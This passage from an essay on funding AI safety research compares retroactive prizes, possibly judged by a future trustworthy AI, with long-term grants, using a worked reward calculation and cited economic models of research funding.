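Such judges might do better than the calculation about the safe decade suggests, because they would not have to rely on survival alone as evidence. They could retrain an old AI system without a particular safety technique and see whether it behaved dangerously. They could also read every paper and trace who had used whose ideas. But they could not recover an unrecorded private conversation, and they might be unable to rerun a political decision. People would also have to trust the AI, which they could reasonably do only if much of the safety research had succeeded.

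Delaney accepts that the promise wouldn't tell anyone what to work on, but thinks it might keep people from spending a critical period getting rich. If the rewards were large enough, doing good could be the best way to make money, at least for people who don't much mind risk.

Suppose a researcher would give up $250,000 in pay to spend a year on AI safety. The researcher sees a 10% chance of doing something worth rewarding, and a 50% chance that a trustworthy judge will exist and pay in 15 years. At a required return of 10%, the reward has to be

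$250,000 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5) × 1.1¹⁵ ≈ $21 million.

A billion-dollar fund could pay 47 such rewards, so the idea isn't absurd for someone rich enough to wait. It would be of very little help to a student who needs a salary next month. Even a rich researcher might value the money less if they expect successful AI to make everyone rich.

People can also delay their work when the reward is uncertain. *Providing Certainty* (Choi, Schlom and Zhu, 2026) models someone deciding when to make an irreversible investment while learning more about its cost. The cheapest way for a sponsor to make the investment worthwhile is to pay only if the cost turns out to be low, but this gives the investor a reason to wait and find out. To get the investment now, the sponsor has to make the investor's gain depend less on the eventual cost, even though both would be better off with less certainty if waiting were impossible.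 A researcher who knows only that a future AI will reward whatever proved important has a similar reason to wait until it is clearer what will prove important.

### What a long grant can do instead

A grant that lasts seven or ten years pays the researcher now, and nobody has to work out which disasters it prevented. It also compares well with a prize on cost when the funder's money grows slowly. If that money grows at 5% a year, the 15-year prize attracts A at an average cost of $201,000 in today's money. For $200,000, the funder could give grants to both A and B without telling them apart, and also get B's 10% chance of success. But if there were nine researchers like B for every A, funding all ten would cost $1 million, and the prize would be a much cheaper way to reach A.

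Long grants can also keep going to the same people out of habit. *Industry-academia research collaboration and knowledge co-creation* (2022) describes this problem with public grants of three to ten years. Funders often support the same groups for years or even decades, and many programmes continue because they received money before. The paper recommends that groups show what their work has achieved and that funders use this evidence when deciding on the next grant. Renewal then rewards past work, but researchers still receive a salary while they do it.

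*A Quest for Knowledge* (2021) supports combining the two methods, using an economic model in which a funder divides a fixed budget between reducing the cost of research in advance and rewarding discoveries afterwards. Either method alone can be best, but when the funder wants a *moonshot*, research far beyond what is already known, the best mix always includes some reward. For work on existential risk, that reward would have to depend on something people can see within a few years, such as other laboratories adopting a safety technique after testing it themselves.
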